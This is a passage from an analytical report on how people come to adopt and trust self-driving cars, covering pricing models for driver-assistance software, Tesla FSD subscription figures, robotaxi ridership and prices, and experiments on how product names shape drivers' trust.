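According to Li and colleagues, Tesla and NIO bundle the hardware, while Xpeng and Li Auto sell it separately. The Chinese market has since moved towards bundling. In February 2025, BYD announced that it would put its God's Eye driver assistance in entry-level cars (Lim, 2025, *BYD expands 'God's Eye' intelligent driving into its entry level cars*). By March 2026, more than 80% of Chinese brands included basic driver assistance at no extra cost, and NIO gave buyers five free years of its more advanced system (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

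Free software, which is not one of the four strategies, lowers the entry barrier further by giving owners time to find out whether a system suits them before they pay anything. Some suppliers see it as a step towards charging. Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Equality Won't Be Free Smart Driving* reports that Yu Kai, the founder of Horizon Robotics, told investors that users' attachment to such systems would eventually support a subscription. Wu Yongqiao, an executive at the parts supplier Bosch, had warned in 2025 that giving advanced systems away with every car would be a disaster for the industry.

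### Which strategy earns the maker most

Li and colleagues explain the maker's choice by four effects, each of which favours one way of selling.

| Effect | Favours | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Extra consumer surplus | Subscription | People who use the system in both stages pay twice, while those who join after the upgrade pay once |
| Consumer abandonment | Licence | The maker keeps the money of people who later find the system unsuitable |
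| Hardware deposit | Optional hardware | People who plan to wait pay for the hardware in advance, even if they never go on to use the software |
| Consumer re-entry | Bundled hardware | Conservatives who change their minds can still buy the software |

A higher α strengthens the re-entry effect, because more conservatives change their minds, and weakens the abandonment effect, because fewer progressives leave. The main propositions follow from the balance between the effects. Li and colleagues fix γ at 1.3 and the hardware cost at a tenth of *v* for the first four propositions.

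| If the maker has already chosen | It earns most with |
|---|---|
| Optional hardware | A licence, except that a subscription wins when α is high and quality is middling |
| Bundled hardware | A licence if α or quality is low, and a subscription if both are high |
| A licence | Optional hardware if quality is low, and bundled hardware if it is high |
| A subscription | Optional hardware if α or quality is low, and bundled hardware if both are high |

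The other two propositions concern bigger upgrades. With bundled hardware, a licence always beats a subscription if the upgrade is big enough. With a licence, bundling always beats optional hardware if both the upgrade and α are big enough. Li and colleagues also found that, with a subscription, the best hardware strategy can switch back and forth as quality rises if α is between about 0.6 and 0.75.

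These rules favour a licence more than they appear to. Under bundling, the model's profit formulas make a subscription more profitable than a licence only if α is above about 0.84. Even when α is 0.9, *q* has to be above about 3.1, which means that a fully confident user would find the car more than three times as valuable with the system on. Thirty percent of vehicle owners told JD Power that they saw no value in an automated car. If that share is a fair guide to compatibility, α is at most 0.7 and a licence is always more profitable.

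When the hardware is optional, a licence and a subscription earn the maker nearly the same profit. Over most of the range where the licence is more profitable, the best subscription fee is almost zero and the maker earns its money from the hardware, so its profit is only negligibly lower than with a licence. At an α of 0.6, the subscription is clearly more profitable only when *q* is between about 1.04 and 1.14. A subscription therefore does little to lower the exit barrier if customers first have to buy expensive hardware.

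The next table gives the most profitable price for each strategy in the worked example. A stage of driving again counts as $10,000, so the hardware costs the maker $1,000 per car. The last column shows how much more the maker earns than it would by selling the car alone.

| Strategy | Best price | People who ever pay, of 2,000 | Extra profit per car sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional hardware, licence | $7,750 for both | 196 | $660 |
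| Optional hardware, subscription | $7,750 for the hardware, almost nothing for the software | 196 | Just under $660 |
| Bundled hardware, licence | $5,960 | 356 | $62 |
| Bundled hardware, subscription | $3,580 per stage | 402 | −$178 |

The strategies with the lowest entry barriers attract the most customers but earn the maker the least, because the maker has to install hardware in every car and most owners never use it. With a licence, bundling becomes the better choice at this α only when *q* reaches about 2.4. So a maker with a mediocre system has a reason to make people decide early, before doubters have time to change their minds.

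The fee can also determine when people start. With bundled hardware, a subscription and an α of 0.6, the most profitable fee drops from 0.32 to 0.22 as *q* passes about 1.26. Below that quality, the maker sets its fee for the upgraded version, and nobody subscribes until the upgrade arrives. An analyst might conclude from the sudden rise in subscriptions that people had begun to trust the system, although nobody's θ had changed.

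### If perceived reliability can change

Of the model's assumptions, the fixed θ conflicts most with the evidence on how people form beliefs. In the model, people cancel only because they find the system incompatible, never because it frightened them.

Small changes in θ would change the example's numbers but not its conclusion. If a widely reported crash lowered everyone's θ by 10% before the second stage, 19% of conservatives would buy the licence instead of 23%. If good news moved everyone's θ a tenth of the way towards complete confidence, about 26% would buy it. The model's thresholds would still apply, with a new θ in each stage.

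A bigger problem is that people would learn different things. Someone who uses the system in the first stage sees how it drives, while someone who waits has to rely on other people's accounts. A subscriber can leave after a bad first month, but a licence holder has already paid and so has a reason to keep trying the system. An exit barrier can therefore help a person correct a belief that is too pessimistic, a benefit that Li and colleagues' model can't represent.

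### If first impressions predict later ones

The AAA Foundation's panel of 316 American drivers suggests that people's first opinion of compatibility helps predict their later one, whereas using the same α for both groups implies that it doesn't. Of the 253 drivers who first preferred Level 2 or higher, 220 (87%) chose it again years later, while only 25 (40%) of the 63 who first preferred Level 0 or Level 1 later chose Level 2 or higher.

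Those drivers named the level of automation they preferred, which only roughly indicates whether they would find a particular product compatible. But random answers would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the real gap may be wider. If 87% of progressives and 40% of conservatives found the product compatible, only 13% of first-stage subscribers in the example would leave, instead of 40%, and about 15% of conservatives would buy a licence later, instead of 23%. Fewer cancellations would weaken the case for licences, and fewer late purchases would weaken the case for bundling.

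Li and colleagues also assume that people who have never used the system learn as much about its fit as people who have. In the Norwegian experiment on shared self-driving vehicles, reading a short description hardly changed how useful people thought the service would be. Conservatives who only hear about a system might therefore change their minds less often than the model implies, unless they get a free trial.

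### If buyers know they might change their minds

Li and colleagues describe buyers as strategic, but the values they assign to each plan omit the chance that the system will turn out not to suit the buyer. A progressive who knew about that 40% chance would have another reason to wait, because they would then pay only if the system still appealed to them after the upgrade.

For such a buyer, buying now beats waiting only if θ is above (*v* + (1 − α)*p*)/(*qv*). In the example, this raises the threshold from 0.667 to 0.72. The share of progressives who buy at once falls from 33% to 28%, and the share who plan to wait doubles from 5% to 10%. The exit barrier is then also an entry barrier, because people hesitate to start something they can't undo. A refund period would reduce both barriers.

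### Tesla's Hardware 3

Li and colleagues assume that buyers know from the start how good the upgraded system will be, and that anyone with the hardware will be able to run it. Tesla's experience contradicts both assumptions. In 2019 the company introduced an onboard computer, Hardware 3, which it said was capable of full self-driving. Some owners paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for the software, and an estimated 4 million cars have the computer, according to Sina Auto's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026).

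In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving because it had one-eighth the memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4. He said Tesla had once believed that Hardware 3 could (The Driven, 2026). Tesla had misjudged the future quality of its own product, and its customers were unlikely to have judged it more accurately.

In the example, if people buy the licence expecting γ to be 1.3 but the upgrade never comes, those with a θ between 0.667 and 0.733 would have been better off declining. They are a fifth of the people who bought at once. Subscribers would lose much less, because they would pay for the second stage only if the system were worth it.

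It is less clear whether owners can add hardware later. Tesla offered Hardware 3 owners discounted trade-ins and a retrofit, but the retrofit means replacing the computer and every camera, and Musk said it would require small factories in major cities (Electrek, 2026). *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) describes how, in October, Tesla passed over a question about when owners would learn whether the upgrade was free, although it answered questions with less support. According to Sina Auto, Musk agreed on 3 December that owners could transfer their licence to a new car and get a discount on it, but he gave no terms and no news of the retrofit.

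Retrofits are evidently possible but hard to provide on a large scale, so assuming they are impossible is probably a fair approximation for now. If they became cheap, making the hardware optional would create a much lower barrier to entry. In the example, 20% of conservatives would buy the hardware and a licence in the second stage for a total of 0.3, compared with 23% when the hardware is bundled and nobody when retrofits are impossible.

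A software licence that stays with the car discourages the owner from switching to a better model, because they lose the software when they sell the car. A licence they could transfer to another Tesla would no longer tie them to one car, but it would still give them a reason to stay with the brand.

### Where the 30% upgrade comes from

Li and colleagues set γ at 1.3 because the rate of disengagements in California's road tests fell by 29% between 2022 and 2023. A 29% fall in disengagements per mile means 41% more miles between disengagements, so the same data could support a γ of 1.4. Li and colleagues also give the distances in kilometres, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024) shows that the totals are in miles. This error does not affect the percentage.

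The totals cover only tests with a safety driver. Companies drove another 3.3 million test miles with nobody at the wheel in the 2023 reporting year, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). A company usually removes the driver when its system is reliable enough, so some of the best driving leaves the data as the technology improves. The true improvement may therefore have been larger than 29%, or smaller if companies moved their tests to easier roads.

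California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, warned in the same release that they were not meant to support broad conclusions about what the technology can do. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it has since dropped the reports because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide meaningful safety insights. The state's April 2026 rules focus instead on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Passengers also notice hard braking, so the new data may be closer to what shapes their beliefs about the cars' reliability.

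Even a perfect measure of failures would not show how much an upgrade is worth to a customer. At the rates that Li and colleagues used, a test car went about 620 miles between disengagements in 2022 and 880 in 2023. Someone who commutes 40 miles a day would notice one about every 22 working days instead of every 16. If they still have to watch the road, that 30% drop in disengagements may be worth very little to them. An upgrade that let them read or sleep could be worth far more, even if the number of failures hardly changed.

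A large enough upgrade can reverse the model's result. The profit formulas imply that, with bundled hardware, a licence is more profitable than a subscription at every α and every starting quality once the size of the upgrade, γ, reaches about 1.65. A change from supervised to unsupervised driving could well exceed that.

### Earlier work on waiting for better products

Economists studied why buyers wait long before self-driving cars existed. Li and colleagues trace the question to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable product competes with its own later sales and would earn more by leasing. Nancy Stokey found in 1981 that this holds if the seller can change its price continuously, but that otherwise the result depends on how long each sales period lasts.

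In the model by Li and colleagues, customers wait for a better system at the same price, rather than for a lower price as in Coase's problem. Because the licence includes the upgrade, anyone who already benefits from the current version has no reason to wait.

Later researchers applied the question to software that improves over time. In 1998, Vidyanand Choudhary and colleagues supported Coase, finding that renting software lets a monopolist reach more customers and benefits both. Li and colleagues often reach the opposite conclusion because, in their model, customers may find that the product doesn't suit them, and renters can then leave. Their model also includes the hardware, which earlier models of software sales left out.

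Jie Zhang and Abraham Seidmann showed in 2010 that uncertainty about future quality favours subscriptions. This may explain Tesla's recent choices better than the newer model by Li and colleagues does. Li and colleagues argue that Tesla sold licences in China because its system was less reliable there, and offered subscriptions in North America because it was more reliable there. By April 2026, Tesla had stopped selling licences in the United States, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). This fits Li and colleagues' account if the system's reliability in the United States had kept improving.

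But Tesla was also promising its biggest upgrade yet. In October it said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, Lambert reports. In the model by Li and colleagues, a company that bundles the hardware and offers so large an upgrade should sell a licence. If customers doubt that the upgrade will arrive on time or work on their car, as Hardware 3 owners have reason to, a subscription is easier to sell because they don't pay for the upgrade in advance. But Tesla may have just wanted a steadier income, and one company's decision can't show which model is right.

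## What do actual subscriptions and rides show?

Payments and rides show what people do, which surveys can't, but they also depend on what companies sell, at what price and where. The number of people paying for Tesla's FSD rose quickly in 2026, and changes in belief probably explain only part of the rise. Robotaxi ridership is even harder to interpret because the companies were expanding into new cities at the same time.

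### Tesla's paying customers

In January 2026, Tesla first published a count of people who had paid for FSD. It had 1.1 million at the end of 2025, up from about 800,000 a year earlier, according to George in *Tesla Says It Has 1.1 Million Full Self-Driving Subscribers, Amid Controveries*. The table's earlier and later figures come from Tesla's first-quarter report, Tesla (2026), and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*. The last column shows the number of paying customers divided by the number of cars Tesla has ever delivered.

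| End of quarter | Paying customers | Rise over the quarter | Share of all Teslas delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.85 million | – | 11.2% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 million | 100,000 | 11.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 million | 90,000 | 12.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million | 60,000 | 12.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 million | 180,000 | 13.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million | 200,000 | 15.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million | 260,000 | 17.1% |

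In October 2025, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said the share of the fleet was "around 12%" (Fortune, 2026). That matches the table, so he was probably using the table's definition.

Tesla calls all these customers "active subscriptions", but many of them bought FSD outright, and Tesla counts them for as long as their car is active. It doesn't count free trials. Tesla took this definition from Elon Musk's pay deal, which includes a target of 10 million active subscriptions. At the third quarter's pace, Tesla would need about eight more years to reach that target, so it has a motive to count generously.

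According to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, about half of the 1.74 million FSD customers, roughly 870,000 people, now pay monthly. The other half paid once, some of them years ago, and would still be counted even if they never used the system again. Their payments show what they believed about the system when they bought it, or what they hoped it would become, but are weak evidence of what they think of it now.

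### Why the count grew faster in 2026

Tesla gained 640,000 paying FSD customers in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 250,000 in the previous nine. In February 2026, it stopped selling FSD for a one-time payment in most markets. People may have signed up because they no longer had to pay thousands of dollars upfront, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

Even before Tesla ended outright sales on 14 February, Americans could choose between paying $8,000 upfront for FSD and paying $99 a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). Tesla had cut the monthly fee from $199 to $99 in 2024, and the February change didn't alter it. The change also had no direct effect on the number of customers, since someone who subscribes instead of buying FSD outright still counts as one customer. The deadline probably led some people to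 buy early, which would have raised the first-quarter number.

The change was bigger at the point of sale. More than 55% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with an FSD subscription in the second quarter, and more than 75% did in the third. *Over 55% of Tesla's new North America deliveries now include FSD* (Juurikas, 2026) calls this close to a default choice and "the strongest demand signal" the software business had produced. The first description weakens the second, because people often accept a default without thinking much about it.

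Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, pointed out that buyers were signing up even though every new Tesla comes with a free month of FSD. Lambert objects that Tesla has not defined the 75%. A subscription renews until the customer cancels it, so some buyers may pay for a while without having decided that FSD is worth $99 a month.

Some buyers may also have subscribed to the whole FSD package only to get Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla removed that feature from the standard equipment of the Model 3 and Model Y in January. These buyers would count as FSD customers even if they never let the car drive itself through a city.

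National surveys suggest that opinion of Level 2 systems has improved slowly over several years, but the share of North American buyers with a subscription rose by nearly 20 percentage points in three months. Beliefs about reliability could hardly have changed that fast, so the way Tesla sells its cars probably explains more of the increase than changes in belief do.

However, new cars in North America can't account for the whole rise in the count. Tesla gained 260,000 customers in the third quarter. If all of them had been North Americans collecting a new car, and 75% of such people subscribed, Tesla would have delivered about 347,000 cars there. That is 71% of the 486,500 it delivered worldwide, which is implausible given its large markets in China and Europe. Many of the new customers must therefore have already owned a Tesla or lived outside North America.

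For existing owners, better software is a more convincing explanation. Around the middle of the year, Tesla began sending a reduced version of its latest software to American owners of cars with the older Hardware 3 computer. This version can park at the destination and handles merges and pedestrians better. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many of these owners signed up as a result, but if the owners of 3% of the roughly 4 million cars did, they would have added 120,000 customers.

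New markets contributed less than the headlines about them suggest. 刘 (2026) reports in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*, a Chinese report on Tesla's results, that FSD had more than 100,000 users in nine EU countries by the end of September. Even if all of them had first paid in 2026, they would be only about a sixth of the 640,000. Some had probably bought the software years earlier and were waiting for permission to use it.

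Cheap loans may have helped Tesla sell cars, but their timing doesn't fit the biggest jump in the share of buyers who subscribed. They could make a subscription easier to afford, since a buyer who borrows $40,000 over six years pays about $88 a month less at 0% interest than at 5%, which nearly covers the subscription. But Tesla offered 0% loans on some Model Ys in the US in the first half of the year, before the jump. Its next reported offer, with rates starting at 1.99%, came only at the end of September.

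The mix of buyers may have changed as well. Tesla says FSD is drawing people to its cars. If so, more of its customers will have wanted the software before buying a car, and the share who subscribe will rise without anyone changing their mind. This is a selection effect, like the one that makes robotaxi riders look more confident in the technology than other people.

### Free trials and cancellations

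The best public figure on what people do after a free trial is low and dates from spring 2024, when Tesla gave owners a free month of FSD and cut the price of FSD. Electrek (2024) reports that the data firm YipitData examined the card payments of about 3,500 owners who took part and found that about 50 of them (1.4%) then bought FSD or subscribed.

Musk replied that the take rate was "much higher than 2%", according to Tesla North (2024). Both statements can be true. A take rate normally covers everyone with the software, including those who bought it with the car. YipitData was looking at owners who had so far decided against FSD, since those who already had it didn't need a trial. It also stopped counting on 5 May, when some owners may still have been deciding.

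Still, these owners already had the hardware and could use the software free for a month, and nearly all of them then declined to pay $99. For most, the price of trying FSD can't have been the main obstacle to adoption. They may have found it unreliable, or reliable but of little use to them, and card payment data can't show which.

The 75% of new North American buyers who subscribed in 2026 can't be fairly compared with that 1.4%, because they were choosing a new car rather than reconsidering an earlier refusal, and the software had changed a great deal in two years. A fair comparison would follow owners who turn down FSD at delivery in 2026 and count how many sign up after their free month.

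In October, Tesla added another way for people to try FSD. Americans can now rent Teslas confirmed to have it through the car-sharing site Turo, according to *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026). This removes the largest barrier to entry, having to own a Tesla. But people who seek out a car with FSD are already curious about it, so their later purchases will not show how a test drive affects everyone else.

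Tesla has published nothing on cancellations, although it says it will report *churn*, the rate at which subscribers leave. Without those figures, the growth in the third quarter is consistent with very different cancellation rates. Suppose an average of 740,000 people paid monthly during the quarter.

| Subscribers who cancel each month | Cancellations in the quarter | New customers needed for a rise of 260,000 | Average time a subscriber stays |
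|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67,000 | 327,000 | 33 months |
| 10% | 222,000 | 482,000 | 10 months |

Tesla would report the same total in both cases, even though most people who try FSD in the first case find that it suits them, while nearly half of the newcomers in the second only replace people who have given up.

Distance driven is a partial substitute. European customers had covered about 50 million kilometres with FSD by July, and more than 160 million by the end of the third quarter. Spread over 100,000 users, the increase averages about 1,100 kilometres each in under three months. That's a lot of driving for people who had only just received the software, but a few enthusiasts may have done much of it, and the others may have used FSD mainly because it was new.

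### What the case shows about starting and stopping

At $99 a month, a subscriber takes nearly seven years to spend the $8,000 that FSD used to cost upfront. Ruth, the hypothetical owner who cancelled after five months, would lose $495. If she had bought FSD outright, she would have lost $8,000, unless the software raised the resale price of her car. Subscribing has been the cheaper choice since 2024 for most people who are unsure whether the system will suit them.

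But some people complained when Musk announced the end of outright purchase. They wanted to own what they paid for and not be "eternally beholden", as one reply quoted by Fortune put it. A subscription is incompatible with these customers' values, so the change created a new barrier to entry for them, however low the fee.

In the two-stage model by Li and colleagues, bundling the hardware with every car lets people who first thought the system unsuitable join later. Tesla's figures support this part of the model best. New North American cars can't explain the growth in the third quarter, so many owners seem to have started paying long after they got the car. Most of them could not have started paying later if they had needed to order the hardware in advance. The model also implies that a better version will bring in people who had been waiting for it. The faster growth in 2026 fits that prediction,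 but it fits several other explanations equally well.

The model's explanation of why people cancel remains untested. Cancellation rates among subscribers who started in the same month would provide a first check. If 40% of them had cancelled by the next major upgrade, the share of that group who still found FSD suitable (α in the model) could be at most about 0.6. To learn why they left, Tesla would also need to ask them, or at least see whether cancellations cluster after hard braking and takeovers.

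The model is also a poor guide to Tesla's switch, because it compares a carmaker that only sells licences with one that only rents the software, while Tesla went from offering both to only renting. The customers most affected were those who preferred to pay once. The model leaves them out because all its buyers pick the plan that is worth most to them.

As people who bought FSD outright scrap or sell their cars, monthly subscribers will make up more of the total. The total will then better reflect confidence in FSD, because subscribers who lose faith in it can cancel. For now, the total would not show a loss of confidence among the 870,000 who paid once.

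### Robotaxi rides

Robotaxi passengers can easily stop using the service, so repeat rides should be a good sign of what they think of it. But the companies' public figures count rides or distance, not people. California's 1.53 million driverless rides in September could have come from 360,000 people who rode about once a week as part of their routine, or from 1.5 million who tried it once and might never come back. JD Power found in 2024 that riders mostly treated the cars as a novelty, but the services were far smaller then.

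Rides also grew because supply grew, as Waymo opened in many new cities during 2026. Someone who books a ride in one of those cities may have wanted one for years. Apollo Go's driverless orders in Shenzhen jumped 170%, which was too fast for word of mouth alone and was probably due largely to more cars or a larger service area. Showing whether people are becoming more willing to use a service would require the number of rides per resident in places where the service area, fleet and fares had stayed the same.

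The supply of rides can also shrink. The news site InsideEVs reported in November that Waymo had pulled its cars off all American highways after a ban in California. Without highways, longer trips will take more time, so some passengers may go back to Uber whatever they think of Waymo's driving.

There are still too few Tesla robotaxis to learn much from. 刘 reports that they had driven a total of nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. Waymo covers that distance in about half a week.

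MyNewsLA reports that 5% of residents in the Los Angeles County survey had used a driverless service in the past year, while 28% had used Uber, Lyft or a similar service with a driver, though driverless services cover only part of the county. Younger people and graduates were more likely to have used them, as in the national surveys, and so were non-Hispanic white and Black residents. About 64 of the 1,280 people surveyed had used one, too few to conclude much about how often they rode or why.

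### Prices

Waymo's passengers have been paying more than they would for a human driver. Around the end of 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that Waymo's rides in the San Francisco Bay Area cost about $20 on average, compared with $17 for Uber and $15 for Lyft. Yet in YouGov's poll, 78% of Americans said they would choose a human driver at the same price. These findings are consistent because a service can fill its cars with a small minority who like it. Those people may value a quiet car, enjoy the novelty, or trust the driving more.

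Apollo Go took the opposite approach in Wuhan, the Chinese city where it first ran driverless cars on a large scale. *From Trial to Deployment* describes its fares as heavily subsidised, at roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares. But the study also compares prices for a sample 4.7-kilometre trip, taken from the companies' apps during the evening rush hour. The trip costs 10.42 yuan by robotaxi and 12 yuan by taxi or ride-hailing, a discount of only 13%. The subsidy may have been shrinking, or may have been smaller at busy times. Either way, the one-third figure is not a reliable guide to what passengers were paying by then.

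### The Wuhan survey

*From Trial to Deployment* gives only weak support for two claims in its abstract, that its evidence comes from "actual users" and that cost sensitivity and intention were the strongest predictors of adoption.

The researchers handed out questionnaires at more than 40 robotaxi stops in October 2024 and ran an online version in March 2025. They kept 336 responses after removing those completed too quickly. Of these respondents, 60.1% had ridden in a robotaxi, but that is a poor estimate for the city as a whole because many of them were recruited at robotaxi stops. More than 80% of the respondents were between 20 and 39.

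The researchers asked people to rank a robotaxi, a taxi, public transport and a private car for ten hypothetical trips of between 4 and 18 kilometres, given the time and cost of each option. "Adoption behaviour" is the number of trips for which a person ranked the robotaxi first. About half of the people ranked it first for at least five trips. The times and fares were realistic, which makes the answers more useful than opinions about an imaginary service, but nobody had to pay for a trip or get into the car.

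The researchers then grouped the survey answers into six factors and estimated how closely each was linked to the number of robotaxi choices. The standardised coefficient was 0.79 for cost sensitivity and 0.29 for intention. Their *t*-values, which divide an estimate by its standard error, were only 0.44 and 0.42. Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they treat a link as real, so the true links could be zero or negative. The negative coefficients for trust and performance are no more reliable.

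The label "cost sensitivity" is also misleading. The factor depends mainly on whether people agreed that they would keep using robotaxis often even if fares matched or slightly exceeded taxi fares, so people with high scores are *less* sensitive to cost. If the link were real, people who don't need a discount would choose robotaxis more, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion that subsidies drive adoption. The link with intention would only show that people who say they plan to use robotaxis also choose them in a questionnaire.

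The simple percentages are more informative. About 66% agreed that the technology was reliable and stable, 80% were willing to try it and 59% planned to use it regularly. Only 36% would keep riding often if the fare were the same as a taxi's or slightly higher, and 34% would not. Since most respondents already considered the technology reliable, whether many of them rode would depend on price rather than reliability. These figures seem to come from 305 people rather than 336, because the published percentages match whole numbers of respondents only with the smaller total.

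### What people say and what they do

People's answers and their behaviour can differ in either direction.

| Group | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, early 2026 | 25% would be comfortable riding alone | 7% had ridden |
| Los Angeles County, early 2026 | 9% thought driverless cars safe from crashes | 5% had used a service in the past year |
| Wuhan, 2024 and 2025 | 80% were willing to try a robotaxi | 60% had ridden |
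| Tesla owners in the 2024 trial | – | 1.4% paid afterwards |

More than three times as many American adults said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car as had ever ridden in one. Most of them live where no robotaxi runs, so the gap isn't evidence that they exaggerated. The gap is much smaller in Wuhan only because the researchers recruited so many people at robotaxi stops.

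Asking about a specific price narrows the gap. In Wuhan, the share who intended to ride regularly dropped from 59% to 36% when the question mentioned a taxi fare.

Subscriptions and rides can also overstate how much people trust the cars. A Tesla buyer who subscribes because the salesperson included it, or because the car no longer steers itself on the motorway without it, looks like an adopter but has not become any more confident in the technology. A tourist who takes a Waymo to have a story to tell may think it slightly dangerous. Renewals and repeat trips would be better evidence than first purchases or first rides, but the companies publish the least about them.

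### Forecasts of adoption

Forecasters often describe the spread of a new product with a model that the American marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969. Some people adopt the product on their own, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and others copy people who already have it. If *M* people will eventually adopt and *N* have done so, the number who adopt next year is

(*p* + *qN*/*M*) × (*M* − *N*)

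Here *p* measures how readily people adopt on their own and *q* how strongly they copy others. Reviews of past products have found averages of about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. With those values, out of 1,000 eventual adopters, 30 adopt in the first year, 40 in the second and 53 in the third. Yearly adoptions peak at about 110 in the eighth year and then fall because fewer people are left to persuade.

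The total *M* reflects compatibility, since it excludes people whom the product will never suit. News of the product's reliability spreads from person to person, which is closer to what *q* measures. Bass's model assumes that *M* and *q* stay constant and that nobody ever stops using the product. These assumptions fit a durable product, such as a refrigerator, better than a monthly subscription.

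A more practical problem is that early sales provide almost no information about *M*. The table shows two imaginary markets for a self-driving system, one with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.4, and the other with *p* = 0.002 and *q* = 0.392.

| Total adopters after | Market of 10 million | Market of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 years | 429,000 | 432,000 |
| 5 years | 1.04 million | 1.07 million |
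| 10 years | 4.7 million | 6.2 million |
| In the end | 10 million | 50 million |

After five years, adoption in the two markets differs by less than 3%, although one market is five times the size of the other. We can't tell from Tesla's seven quarterly totals whether FSD will level off at 3 million customers or reach Musk's 10 million. The totals also mix outright buyers with subscribers and span a change in how Tesla sells the software.

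In one of the boldest forecasts, the analysts James Arbib and Tony Seba predicted in *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017) that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving the technology. In June 2026, Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week, or around 0.006% of the roughly 63 billion that Americans drive. To reach 95% by the end of 2030, robotaxi mileage would have to double about every four months.

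Arbib and Seba based their forecast mainly on cost. They expected robotaxi rides to be so much cheaper than owning a car that people would switch almost at once. Waymo still charges more than Uber, so that part of the theory remains untested. The forecast failed first on supply, because companies took far longer than expected to make driverless cars that regulators would allow and to open them to the public.

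Prateek Bansal and Kara Kockelman were more cautious. In a 2017 paper, they used a survey of 2,167 Americans to estimate that between 24.8% and 87.2% of the country's cars would have Level 4 automation by 2045. The lower figure assumed that the technology's price would fall by 5% a year and that willingness to pay would not rise. The higher one assumed that the price would fall by 10% a year and willingness to pay would rise by 10% a year.

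The range is wide enough that it will probably include the actual figure, but the upper end, 87% by 2045, already looks doubtful. By early December 2026, Americans owned almost no Level 4 cars, and Tesla was still preparing to deliver the first Cybercabs. Americans buy about 16 million new cars a year and have about 290 million on the road, so to reach 87% by 2045, almost every car sold from about 2029 onwards would have to be Level 4. The lower end is still achievable, because it would take less than five years of sales at that rate, or a smaller share of sales over a longer period.

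*From Trial to Deployment* cites a newer estimate, by Jiang, Chen and Paschalidis, that robotaxis could take 98% of the market for travel before 2057. This estimate may prove more accurate than the forecast for 2030, at least because it allows 27 more years. But it leaves almost no room for people who like to drive, and in surveys about three in ten Americans still see no use for a self-driving car or say they would never buy one.

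## What brings people's trust closer to what the system can do?

A company that sells rides or subscriptions gains from almost any rise in trust, but its customers gain only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Too little trust can keep people from using a safe robotaxi, and too much can lead drivers of Level 2 cars to stop supervising. The remedies researchers have tested mostly improve what people know about the system and have less effect on how they drive.

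### Evidence of both errors

In 2018, 40% of people expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car by themselves, according to AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018). In 2023, 22% of Americans told AAA that such systems could drive unsupervised, which was still too much trust. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since only the 2023 figure refers to driving "without any supervision". Nearly one in ten drivers in the 2023 survey thought they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. In JD Power's 2023 survey, 22% took "Tesla" or "Autopilot" to mean full autonomy, CarExpert reports.

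These mistakes can change how people drive. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a German simulator experiment on this by Körber and colleagues (2018). Some drivers received an introduction to a Level 3 system that promoted trust in it, and others received one that lowered trust. The drivers encouraged to trust the system spent more time looking away from the road and stepped in less often when its driving was questionable. They also reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

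Level 2 systems need the driver's help often enough that inattention is dangerous. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, cite AAA road tests of five such systems, in which something went wrong about once every 8 miles, such as the car leaving its lane or failing to slow down. At that rate, someone who commutes 40 miles a day would encounter about five problems a day. If they looked away at random for a tenth of the drive, they would miss about one problem every two days. Most of these would not end in a crash, and software has improved since those tests.

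Los Angeles County residents' doubt about driverless cars is the clearest case of too little trust. Evidence about driver assistance is harder to interpret, because annoyance with a feature that works is a problem of compatibility rather than trust. In a British survey by the road safety charity Brake (2023), 41% of drivers had switched off at least one safety feature, mostly because they found it annoying.

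### Names and descriptions

Singer and Jenness ran the most informative experiment on product names. They recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. They all drove the same Cadillac, with its badges covered, using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. Half were told the system was called "DriveAssist" and were given material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and were given material that stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the same essential safety information, and neither contained anything false.

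After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a collision in all eight situations that the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system. The participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway.

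| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
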